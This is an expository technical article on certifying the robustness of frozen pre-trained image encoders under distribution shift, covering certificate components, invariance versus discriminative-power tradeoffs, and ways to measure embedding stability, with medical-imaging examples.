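# Certifying the robustness of pre-trained feature extractors under distribution shift

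## What is being certified, and what a certificate says

A pre-trained feature extractor, or encoder, is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a fixed-length list of numbers. Other programs then work from those numbers instead of the input. Developers usually train an encoder once, on a very large dataset, and many people then build on it without retraining it. The data they feed it often differ from the data it was tested on, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner or started to see a different mix of patients. Such a difference is called a distribution shift. Certifying an encoder's robustness means proving a bound on how much its behaviour can change across a stated range of shifts.

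Certification here means a mathematical or statistical guarantee, not a regulator's approval. A manufacturer that sells an AI diagnostic device in the European Union must ensure that the whole product complies with the law. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which will now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. A proved bound on an encoder might serve as evidence of compliance, but it cannot replace the regulatory process.

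### Encoder, embedding and head

An encoder turns an input into a vector, called the input's embedding. A head is a small model trained on embeddings to do one task. If f is the encoder and h the head, the prediction for an input x is h(f(x)). *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a typical setup. The researchers froze DINOv3-7B, an image encoder from Meta with about seven billion parameters, so its weights did not change during training. The encoder turned each chest X-ray into 4,096 numbers, and a head with about 2.1 million parameters learned to turn those numbers into labels.

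A hospital could train more heads on the same embeddings for other purposes. *DINOv3* (2025) uses the frozen encoder as the base for object detection, image segmentation, and depth estimation.

The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that many large encoders scale every embedding to length 1. For these embeddings, cosine similarity and ordinary distance carry the same information, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.32, and 0.99 to about 0.14.

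Some changes to an input should not change the answer. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) give the example of a mammogram in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, where the label is whether the tissue is cancerous and the identity of the hospital is a nuisance. An encoder is stable to a nuisance if its embeddings move little when the nuisance changes. It has discriminative power if its embeddings separate the inputs that the task must distinguish.

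Robustness is easier to define for a classifier than for an encoder, because a classifier outputs a label that should stay the same when the input changes slightly. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) uses the standard definition: a classifier F has certified radius R at an input x if F(x + δ) = F(x) for every change δ of size less than R. An encoder on its own outputs no label, so a certificate can only bound how far the embedding moves. Whether a given movement matters depends on a head that may not exist yet. Which input changes count as nuisances also depends on the task. For example, the make of the scanner is irrelevant to a diagnosis, but it is exactly what a technician auditing equipment needs to identify.

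Qu and colleagues deal with this by splitting the certification between a company and its clients. The company offers an encoder as a cloud service, and clients train heads on the embeddings without access to the encoder's weights. A client first calculates how far an embedding can move before the head's prediction might change. The company then converts that distance into a size of input change that provably keeps the embedding within it. A movement of 0.3 might change one client's prediction but not another's, so the company cannot complete the guarantee without knowing the head.

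Sharing also spreads faults. If an encoder gives two different X-rays the same embedding, no head h can tell them apart, because h(f(x)) is the same for both. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) uses the word homogenization for the sameness of systems derived from one model, and raises the possibility that they all fail in the same way. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which a field builds nearly everything on one or a few models. How often such shared failures occur is an empirical question. People who retrain the encoder for their own task may remove a fault, but people who train only a head have much less room to do so. Sharing also makes an encoder certificate attractive, since a bound proved once is available to everyone downstream.

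### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier that takes a chest X-ray X and outputs a diagnosis Y, such as bacterial pneumonia. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of image and diagnosis occurs. It can be factored as either P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y), and the standard kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a hospital replaces its scanner and the new images are darker, but the probability of each diagnosis given a particular image stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) list scanner differences as a common cause of this shift.

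Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, an outbreak might raise the share of patients with pneumonia from 10% to 30% without changing how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. If a classifier catches 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients, half of the patients it flags have pneumonia before the outbreak, and 79% do during it. A positive result is more likely to be correct during the outbreak, even though the classifier's accuracy on each group hasn't changed.

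Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues give an example that fits the same hospital: doctors might have labelled certain hazy patches bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Stability does not help here, because the correct label has changed even though the image and its embedding have not.

Real cases don't always fit these definitions neatly, and the terms vary between authors. Dombrowski and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the image determines the label, and "label shift" for those in which the disease causes the image. Abdelsamea and colleagues add a fourth kind, conditional shift, in which P(X|Y) changes because a disease looks different on another scanner or in another population. A new scanner can therefore be classed as either covariate shift or conditional shift. The assumption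 that a new scanner leaves P(Y|X) unchanged is also worth checking. If its images are noisier and hide faint signs of disease, a clear-looking X-ray is weaker evidence than before that the patient is healthy.

The head receives only embeddings, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) warns that covariate shift in the inputs may not carry over to transformed inputs when the transformation loses information. For example, an encoder might give the same embedding to two types of X-ray, one whose patients are always ill and one whose patients are always healthy. If the two types are equally common, a patient with that embedding has a 50% chance of being ill. If the ill type grows to 90% of these X-rays, the chance rises to 90%. This is covariate shift for the images, because P(Y|X) has not changed, but it is concept shift for the embeddings. A guarantee that assumes covariate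 shift therefore has to specify whether that assumption applies to the images or the embeddings.

### Test scores, statistical guarantees and worst-case proofs

Three kinds of evidence can support a claim that such a system is reliable, and they differ in how far they apply beyond the available data.

Suppose the hospital's classifier gets 950 out of 1,000 test X-rays right. Its test score of 95% measures its accuracy on those 1,000 images only. In an overview of methods for neural networks, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) say that robustness tests in general are unlikely to cover a large enough variety of inputs to guarantee performance.

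A statistical guarantee extends the score to a population. If the 1,000 patients are independent random draws from the hospital's patients, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a lower limit on the true accuracy that holds with probability at least 1 − α:

true accuracy ≥ observed accuracy − √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the amount subtracted is about 0.039, so the hospital can claim at least 91.1% accuracy with 95% confidence. The claim covers untested patients if they come from the same population as the tested ones, but a new scanner is enough to break that condition. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, gives the same kind of guarantee.

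A worst-case proof covers every member of a stated set. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, define it for classifiers through a procedure that tries to verify an input. If any change to the input within a given radius would make the prediction wrong, the procedure must return "not verified", either always (a deterministic guarantee) or with probability at least 1 − α (a probabilistic one). Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over random changes to its input, gives a probabilistic guarantee, so one claim can combine worst-case proof with statistical confidence.

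A result of "not verified" may mean that the prediction is fragile, or only that the method was too loose to prove it robust. Exact verification is computationally intractable for large networks, so practical methods compute a conservative lower bound on robustness. Attacks, which search for a damaging change, give an upper bound. If an attack succeeds on 10% of images and a proof covers 60%, the share that is truly robust is between 60% and 90%.

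ISO/IEC groups methods slightly differently, into statistical, formal and empirical, and puts both test scores and confidence statements under "statistical". According to a later draft standard in the same series, ISO/IEC (2025), methods based on sampling can explore a whole input space and find counterexamples, but unlike a formal proof they are not sound, meaning that they can miss a violation.

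### The five parts of a certificate

Every certificate has an object that it certifies, a set of changes that it covers, a bound, a confidence level and some assumptions. If one of these is missing, a reader may learn very little from the others, even if they are accurate.

The object is whatever the guarantee is about. For an encoder and its heads there are three main candidates:

- the embedding: cos(f(x), f(x′)) ≥ c for every changed input x′ in the set;
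- the prediction: h(f(x′)) = h(f(x)) for every x′ in the set;
- the average accuracy: at least a, for every distribution of patients in the set.

These guarantees are not interchangeable. A bound on the embedding doesn't involve labels, so it cannot by itself give an accuracy. A model can have an average accuracy of 90% and still make all its errors on the same tenth of the patients.

The set of changes can be all alterations of an image up to a certain size, and the certified radius is then the largest size at which the guarantee holds. It can also be a named operation with a range of settings, such as JPEG compression between two quality levels, or, for guarantees about populations, a collection of distributions. ISO/IEC's draft would require organisations to define and document the intended domain of use and the unusual conditions they are assessing. In mid-2026, ISO/IEC still listed the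 draft as under development, at the close of voting.

The bound is the number itself, and it can be true but uninformative. Every pair of embeddings has a cosine similarity of at least −1, so a certificate with c = −1 holds for any encoder and is called vacuous. Even a bound that looks strong has to be compared with how far apart the samples are. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that a certified radius of 2 might include all the other samples in a dataset or none of them. Similarly, if X-rays of different patients typically have a similarity of 0.97, a guarantee of 0.95 allows an embedding to move further than the typical distance between two patients' embeddings.

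A certificate should include both a confidence percentage and the source of randomness it refers to. That source may be the random sampling used to compute the certificate for a single image, or the random selection of test patients. If each image's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, a hospital that certifies 10,000 images should expect about ten false certificates.

Assumptions are everything the proof relies on but does not establish. Typical ones are that the deployed encoder has the same weights as the certified one, that the hospital prepares images in the same way, and that test patients were independent draws with correct labels. One that is easy to overlook is that the hardware stays the same. According to ISO/IEC's draft, moving a network to different hardware can change its numerical accuracy and therefore its robustness.

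### A complete certificate and a misleading one

Here is an invented certificate with all five parts, for an encoder that averages its embeddings over random noise:

> This certificate applies to one chest X-ray, 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For any change to the pixels with a Euclidean size below 0.5, the embedding of the changed image will have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the embedding of the original. The calculation uses random sampling, which has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false bound for this image. The guarantee assumes that the hospital uses the same encoder weights, image preparation and noise averaging as the people who certified it.

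And here is the same certificate without its set of changes:

> The encoder is certified robust for this chest X-ray. With 99.9% confidence, the embedding will keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the original embedding, provided the hospital uses the same encoder weights, image preparation and noise averaging as the certification.

The certificate may not cover the changes that worry the hospital, such as the new scanner or a patient lying at a slight angle, though someone there will probably assume it does. The Euclidean size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The image has 50,176 pixels, and the square root of that is 224. Brightening every pixel by one step on the usual 255-step grey scale is therefore a change of size 224/255, or about 0.88. This change is outside the certificate, even though no radiologist would notice it. The certificate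 does cover changing a single pixel by nearly half the full range. Rotations also tend to fall outside, and Cullen and colleagues use such geometric changes as an example of what distance-based guarantees are unlikely to cover.

Their wider complaint is that people read certificates as promises of security. They write mainly about attackers, who can search for whatever a certificate leaves out. That part of the argument has less force for ordinary distribution shift, such as the shift caused by a different scanner, because no one is searching for those gaps. Another part applies in full. A certificate for a prediction bounds the distance to the nearest input that would change the predicted class, but that class may already be wrong. Their example is a classifier that outputs the same class, with the same score, for every input. It can be certified everywhere but is useless. The equivalent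 encoder gives every image the same embedding. All its cosine similarities equal 1, so it satisfies any stability certificate at any radius, but no head could learn anything from it.

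## Why ignoring nuisances can cost discriminative power

An encoder that learns to ignore a nuisance can lose information that a downstream head needs. How much it loses depends largely on whether the nuisance can change the correct answer and whether it is correlated with that answer. A practitioner can investigate both before choosing an encoder.

### When a small change turns one class into another

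Suppose an encoder f moves an embedding by at most L for each unit of change to the input. If x and x′ differ by a change of size r, then

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · r

A small L means high stability. Suppose also that embeddings of different classes are always at least a distance m apart. If some change of size r turns a member of one class into a member of another, both conditions apply to the same pair of images:

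m ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · r, so L ≥ m / r

The closer two classes lie in the input, the faster the embedding has to move to keep them apart.

The invented X-ray certificate in the previous section covers changes of Euclidean size below 0.5, which can include changes that matter, such as erasing a nodule. If a faint nodule covers 4 by 4 pixels, each 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, erasing it is a change of size √(16 × 0.1²) = 0.4. The certificate therefore guarantees that the features of the X-rays with and without the nodule have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, yet it doesn't cover an invisible brightening of the whole image.

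Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean size 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird plainly visible. They also proved that finding a distance that avoids this problem is as hard as the original classification task. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could label any image by its nearest neighbour.

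It is more practical to set a separate limit for each named nuisance. If a nuisance never changes the class, L can be zero for that nuisance without losing discriminative power. If it changes the class only when it is large, the smallest usable L depends on how large it must be. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so keeping the two digits 0.9 apart requires an L of at least 0.9/180, or 0.005 per degree. If an encoder has that L, scanning a page 10 degrees askew moves its output by at most 0.05, so it can tolerate tilted pages and still distinguish the two digits. An encoder that ignores rotation completely has L = 0, which makes m = 0 as well, so it cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

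In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) derived a lower bound on the error rate of a model with such complete invariance. They group together all the inputs that the model must treat alike, such as a digit in all its rotated positions. The model gives one answer per group, so at best it gives the group's most common label and gets the inputs with other labels wrong. Adding up these unavoidable errors over all the groups gives the bound. With ten equally common printed digits, 6s and 9s make up 20% of the data, and a model that can't tell them apart gets at least half of them wrong, so the bound is 10%.

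In their experiment, a network built to ignore quarter turns and mirror flips classified 92.5% of printed digits correctly, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. It scored 63% on 6s and 76% on 9s, where the ordinary network scored about 95% and 96%. On the other eight digits it did about as well or slightly better. Its overall accuracy exceeded the predicted ceiling of 90%, probably because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. With handwritten digits, ignoring turns and flips caused less obvious confusions. Accuracy on 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a flipped handwritten 2 can look like a 5, and 4s and 7s also became harder to tell apart.

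Invariance to a change can also hurt when that change never occurs in the data. Wang and colleagues had a robot push a red block to the left and a yellow one to the right on a table whose two sides were different shades of grey. The data never included a mirror image of the table, so treating mirror images alike was consistent with every example. But a network that did so could tell left from right only by learning the shades, which made the task harder. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

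### An encoder that ignores shifts and keeps detail

An encoder can be stable without losing detail. In *Group Invariant Scattering*, Mallat (2011) used fixed filters, with no training, to build an encoder that tolerates shifts and slight stretching of an image.

An older way to ignore shifts is to break the image into waves with a Fourier transform and keep only the strength of each wave. Shifting the image leaves these strengths unchanged, but stretching it changes them, especially for fine detail. If an image consists mainly of waves of frequency ξ, stretching it by a small fraction s changes the strengths by an amount proportional to s · ξ. Since ξ can be arbitrarily large, no single constant L bounds the change by L · s for every image. Blurring the image would give stability but erase the fine detail.

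Mallat's scattering transform uses wavelets, which are short, localized waves. High-frequency wavelets respond to a wide band of frequencies, so slightly stretching the image changes their response only a little. The transform filters the image with wavelets of many sizes and orientations, takes the absolute value of each response, and averages it over a window. Averaging removes fine variation, which the transform recovers by filtering the absolute values again before averaging. It then repeats the process, and the averages from all the rounds make up the embedding.

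Write S for the transform, and τ for a map of how far each point of the image x moves. Mallat's condition for stability is

‖S(x) − S(x_τ)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · (max |∇τ| + max |∇²τ|)

x_τ is the deformed image and C is a constant. The two terms in brackets measure how unevenly the points move, and both are zero if every point moves by the same amount. Enlarging the image by 2% makes the first term 0.02 and leaves the second at zero, so the embedding moves by at most 0.02 · C · ‖x‖.

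Mallat proved that, for suitable wavelets, the transform is stable to deformation in this sense and preserves the size of the signal, so ‖S(x)‖ = ‖x‖. It approaches invariance to translations as the window grows. Preserving size rules out the useless constant encoder, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between any two classes. The designer still has to decide which changes to ignore. Mallat extended the method to rotations, and using that version on digits would again confuse 6 with 9.

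### When the nuisance is correlated with the label

An encoder can also lose information about the class by ignoring a nuisance that doesn't affect the class but is correlated with it in the data.

Suppose 80% of the samples at hospital A are tumours and 20% at hospital B. The hospital doesn't make a sample a tumour, so a developer might train the encoder until nobody can tell from the embeddings which hospital a sample came from. The embeddings then have the same distribution at both hospitals, and any head calls the same share q of samples tumours at each. If 80% of samples are tumours and the head flags a share q, it must be wrong on at least the difference:

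error at A ≥ |0.8 − q|

error at B ≥ |q − 0.2|

error at A + error at B ≥ |0.8 − q| + |q − 0.2| ≥ 0.6

At least one hospital therefore has an error rate of 30% or more, even if the original images would have allowed perfect diagnosis. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general form of this result, in which the error rates of any two groups sum to at least the gap between their label rates. The overall error rate can still be low. If hospital A supplies 95% of the samples, a head that makes no errors there and gets 60% wrong at B has an overall error of only 3%.

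The bound weakens gradually as alignment becomes less complete. Zhao and Gordon measure the remaining difference between the two embedding distributions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the total variation is 0.1, the errors must sum to at least 0.5, and at 0.6 the bound falls to zero.

Another experiment used US census data to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year while hiding their gender from the model's internal features. The share of high earners was 31.0% among men and 11.3% among women, so hiding gender completely would force the error rates for men and women to sum to at least 0.197. The ordinary model's error rates already summed to 0.275. A moderate setting raised the sum to 0.295 and cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners from 0.189 to 0.032. The strongest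 setting raised the sum by a further 0.065, to 0.360, but cut the gap only to 0.028.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, give a general result in terms of information. Let Y be a yes-or-no label, A a nuisance with two values, and Z the embedding. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures in bits how uncertain it is, and I(Y; Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about Y. Δ is the gap between the label rates. If the input determines both Y and A, the most that an embedding independent of A can reveal about the label is

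max I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − Δ · H(A)

An appendix to the paper extends the analysis to noisy data. If the two hospitals are the same size, H(Y) and H(A) are both 1 bit and Δ is 0.6, which leaves 0.4 bits out of 1.

The best possible encoder can give one embedding to 20% of the samples at each hospital, all tumours, and another to a different 20% at each, all healthy. It loses the other 0.6 bits on the remaining 60%, which are all tumours at A and all healthy at B. These samples must share an embedding, because separating them would reveal the hospital.

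The same work also shows that an embedding that keeps all the information about the label must contain at least I(A; Y) of information about the nuisance, which is about 0.28 bits here. This is because the diagnosis helps predict the hospital. Guessing "hospital A" for every tumour and "hospital B" for every healthy sample would be right 80% of the time.

Requiring embeddings to be independent of the hospital given the label avoids this loss of discriminative power. Tumour samples should have the same distribution of embeddings at both hospitals, and so should healthy samples, but the proportions of the two can differ. An encoder that gives all tumours one embedding and all healthy samples another meets this condition and allows perfect diagnosis. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) takes this approach and calls methods that align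 the overall embedding distributions "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses equalized odds, the corresponding condition for predictions, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive and false positive rates in each group.

Matching within each label also prevents a failure that can occur even when the label rates are equal. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives an example in which the embeddings of two sites match perfectly overall, but the positives at one site overlap the negatives at the other. Any head's error rates at the two sites then sum to 1.

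However, checking the condition requires labelled samples from both hospitals, whereas comparing the overall distributions requires no labels. Meeting the condition also doesn't make positive results equally reliable everywhere. As in the earlier pneumonia outbreak, they are more reliable where the disease is common. If a head catches 90% of tumours and clears 90% of healthy samples at both hospitals, its positive results are correct 97% of the time at A but only 69% at B.

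### Models that ignore too much

A model can ignore something important even if it wasn't designed to. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that they could run backwards, from its outputs to an image. Its final layer has 1,000 numbers that determine the class and many more that the classifier doesn't use. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards to produce an image. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network's error rate on the ImageNet photo collection was 29.5%, similar to the 24.7% to 30.4% of four common networks of the time. An approximate version of the method also worked on a standard network.

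Another of their experiments suggests why this happens. They added one pixel to each handwritten digit in the training data, and its position indicated the digit. A standard network learned to classify the training images perfectly, but it got 74% of the test images wrong when the pixel was removed. Ordinary training rewards a correct answer whichever clue it comes from, so it did little to make the network learn the shapes of the digits. Jacobsen and colleagues then added a penalty for leaving information about the label in the unused numbers, which cut the error of their reversible network from 57% to 35%.

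These results concern a classifier's final outputs, and an encoder's embedding may hold much more information. In the reversible network, the missing information remained in the numbers the classifier didn't use, and a new classifier trained on those numbers did better than the original. But if a frozen encoder has discarded a feature, no head can recover it.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) later found a related effect in a network trained to resist small changes. It substantially changed 120 photographs from 12 classes while keeping the network's output for the class at the same level. This is weaker evidence because the paper held only one output fixed, and an image can change a great deal without changing its class.

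Tramèr and colleagues showed that a robustness certificate can guarantee excessive invariance. They studied a published classifier of handwritten digits with a proved accuracy of at least 87%, even if someone changes every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they looked for changes within that limit that would make people see a different digit. Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 images altered by a program, and for 44 of the 50 altered by hand by one of the researchers.

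| Test images | Agreement with people's labels |
|---|---|
| 100 altered by a program | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | 12% |

The classifier gave 96% of the program's images their original label, much as its certificate implied. The proof was correct, but it covered changes large enough to alter the correct label. A certified radius is useful only if it is smaller than the smallest change that turns the input into another class, and the size of that change varies from image to image.

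Networks trained to resist small pixel changes were generally worse at recognizing when those changes had turned one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.3. They used images that had been changed within that limit and that people now saw as a different digit. The network agreed with people on none of these images, while an ordinary network agreed on 33%. The sample was small, because only 21 of 100 images met the 70% threshold at that limit. But the pattern held across many networks, including some trained to resist changes below 0.1. All the tests used handwritten digits, because no other image task then had strongly robust models.

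The two goals are partly compatible. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well made networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error when networks train on both kinds of altered image at once rather than one after the other. It also found that the earlier program for altering digits often assigned them the wrong new label. This doesn't affect the agreement figures above, which use people's labels.

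### Tasks that need opposite invariances

A property that is a nuisance for one prediction head can be what another head needs to predict. In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) tested this with three encoders that differed only in what training taught them to ignore. Each learned to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same photograph and different embeddings to different photographs. One encoder was trained with crops and mirror flips, which change where things are. Another was trained with colour changes, conversion to grey, and blur. The default encoder was trained with all of these alterations, as was usual at the time.

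Each encoder was less sensitive than the other to the kind of change it was trained to ignore. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of original and rotated images was 0.70 for the encoder trained to ignore position and 0.09 for the one trained to ignore colour. After a change in hue, the similarity was 0.42 for the position encoder and 0.99 for the colour encoder.

They then froze the encoders and trained linear heads for several tasks. The scores below are accuracy for the recognition tasks and, for the location tasks, R², the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions explain.

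| Task | Ignores position | Ignores colour | Default | All three joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (CIFAR10) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Recognising flowers (Flowers) | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Locating points on a face (300W) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Locating body joints (Leeds Sports Pose) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The encoder that ignored colour was the best at locating points on a face, but it was no better at recognising flowers than an untrained network (0.21). The default encoder did well on recognition but was much worse at locating facial points. The two specialist encoders differed little on body joints, so the conflict is not equally strong for every task.

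Concatenating the three embeddings gave the best average over six tasks, 0.71 compared with 0.67 for the default encoder. Part of that gain came from size alone, since concatenating the embeddings of three separately trained default encoders gave an average of 0.69. On faces, however, the first combination scored 0.65 and the three default encoders together scored 0.52.

Concatenating embeddings keeps more information but doesn't make the result more stable. The squared movement of the concatenated embedding is the sum of the squared movements of its parts, so a change of hue moves the whole at least as far as it moves the most colour-sensitive part. Certifying each part separately is more useful, because a head whose task doesn't depend on colour can use only the stable part.

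When planned tasks disagree about a change, it is usually safer for the encoder to keep the information and for each head to ignore what it doesn't need. When they agree, the practitioner still needs to know how far the change can go. To find out, they can copy the human study by Tramèr and colleagues. They would alter test images by increasing amounts, mix them with untouched ones, and ask specialists to label them without knowing which were altered. The smallest change that alters the specialists' answers is an upper limit on a sensible certified radius. The search for that change has to be thorough, because a casual one could make a radius look much safer than it is. At the same limit of 0.4, the program changed people's answers on 37% of the digits, while a person with an image editor changed them on 88%.

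## Measuring what a frozen encoder ignores and what it keeps

Once a practitioner has decided which changes an encoder should ignore, they can test whether it does. The encoder is frozen, so the tests need only its embeddings, and most of the effort goes into choosing the samples. The steps are:

1. List the nuisances to expect at the deployment site, such as scanner, stain, compression and lighting.
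2. Collect samples in which the class and each nuisance vary separately.
3. Measure how far embeddings move when only the nuisance changes.
4. Train small classifiers, called probes, to predict the class and the nuisance from the embeddings.
5. Find out which of the two dominates when they compete, for example whether a tumour's embedding lies closer to tumours from another hospital or to healthy tissue from its own.

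The results apply only to the samples tested, but they help a practitioner choose an encoder worth certifying and decide which nuisances are most important for the certificate to cover.

### Samples that separate class from nuisance

The best samples show the same object twice, with only the nuisance changed. Software can make such pairs for compression or blur, but a change of equipment requires imaging the object again. For *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) photographed 730 objects and scenes from the same angle with both a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. For *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of consecutive tissue slices that covers 91 combinations of scanner and stain.

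When pairs are unavailable, a balanced sample is the next best option. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) uses 20,400 tiles, or small crops from microscope slides, from the Camelyon lymph-node collection. There are 5,100 tiles for each combination of tissue (tumour or normal) and hospital (one of two), so knowing the hospital does not help predict the tissue. Without this balance, a class probe can succeed by recognising the hospital instead of the tissue. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different tumour rates, a probe could reach 80% accuracy this way.

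Tiles from one slide also resemble each other, whatever they show. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven encoders on nine prostate slides from nine patients, each containing benign tissue and at least two grades of cancer. Classifiers were right 72% to 80% of the time when they had been trained on other tiles from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% of the time on a slide they had not been trained on. A random split of tiles into training and test sets would have hidden this gap. Grisi and colleagues avoid a similar problem by never comparing a tile with others from its own slide.

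### How far the embedding moves

Liu and colleagues measure movement with a quantity they call DivergenceRadius. They edit an image at several strengths, compute an embedding for each version, including the original, and find the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. The radius of that ball is

R = min over c of max over k in K of ‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖

where P(x, k) is the image x edited with setting k, K is the range of settings, and c is the centre of the ball. All embeddings have length 1, so R runs from 0, when every version has the same embedding, to 1.

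A simpler measure takes the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions and rescales it as (1 − cos)/2, but it underrates some kinds of scatter. For example, if three versions of an image have unit-length embeddings 120 degrees apart in a plane, the embeddings sum to zero and their lowest cosine similarity is −0.5. This measure gives them a score of 0.75, while the smallest ball around them has radius 1.

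Liu and colleagues list five properties a measure should have. It should lie between 0 and 1, never fall when the range of settings grows, equal 0 when nothing moves, equal 1 when the embeddings cancel out, and stay the same if the whole embedding space rotates. DivergenceRadius has all five, but the cosine measure does not always equal 1 when the embeddings cancel out. This made little practical difference, because no edit they tried scattered embeddings that widely, and the two measures led to the same findings.

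The radius was usually computed from five evenly spaced settings. Adding settings can enlarge the ball but never shrink it, so a radius based on five may be too low, which makes DivergenceRadius a measurement rather than a certificate.

They tested four versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and two of DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone. In the CLIP family, vision transformers were more stable than convolutional networks of similar size under all nine edits. Neither training method produced the more stable model under every edit. For models of the same size tested on the same photographs, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Size was a poor predictor of stability, since larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones but the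 larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

The edits also made classifiers less accurate. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of photographs of dishes.

| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
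| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

The CLIP system had no trained head. It used zero-shot classification, choosing the class whose written name had the embedding closest to the image's. The DINOv2 system used a trained linear head, so the columns compare whole systems, not just encoders.

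Edits that moved embeddings further generally reduced accuracy more, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 across the nine edits. But on ImageNet, glass blur reduced CLIP's accuracy more than defocus blur did, even though defocus blur moved the embeddings most.

A small radius can also be misleading, because accuracy may still fall. CLIP's average radius for defocus blur is 0.108. Two points in a ball of that radius are at most 0.216 apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.977, yet the same blur cut accuracy from 68.4% to 60.1%. The movement, like a certificate's bound, has to be judged against the distance between classes.

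The results also depend on the strengths tested. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) applied eleven changes to pathology images at increasing strengths and searched for the most damaging version at each strength. They scored linear heads on twelve frozen pathology encoders by AUC, the probability that a head ranks a random positive sample above a random negative one. Their Perturbation Performance Index, the AUC averaged over all strengths, was about 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression (0.5 is chance), 0.6 to 0.75 for changes in stain, and 0.8 to 1.0 for geometric changes such as rotation and cropping.

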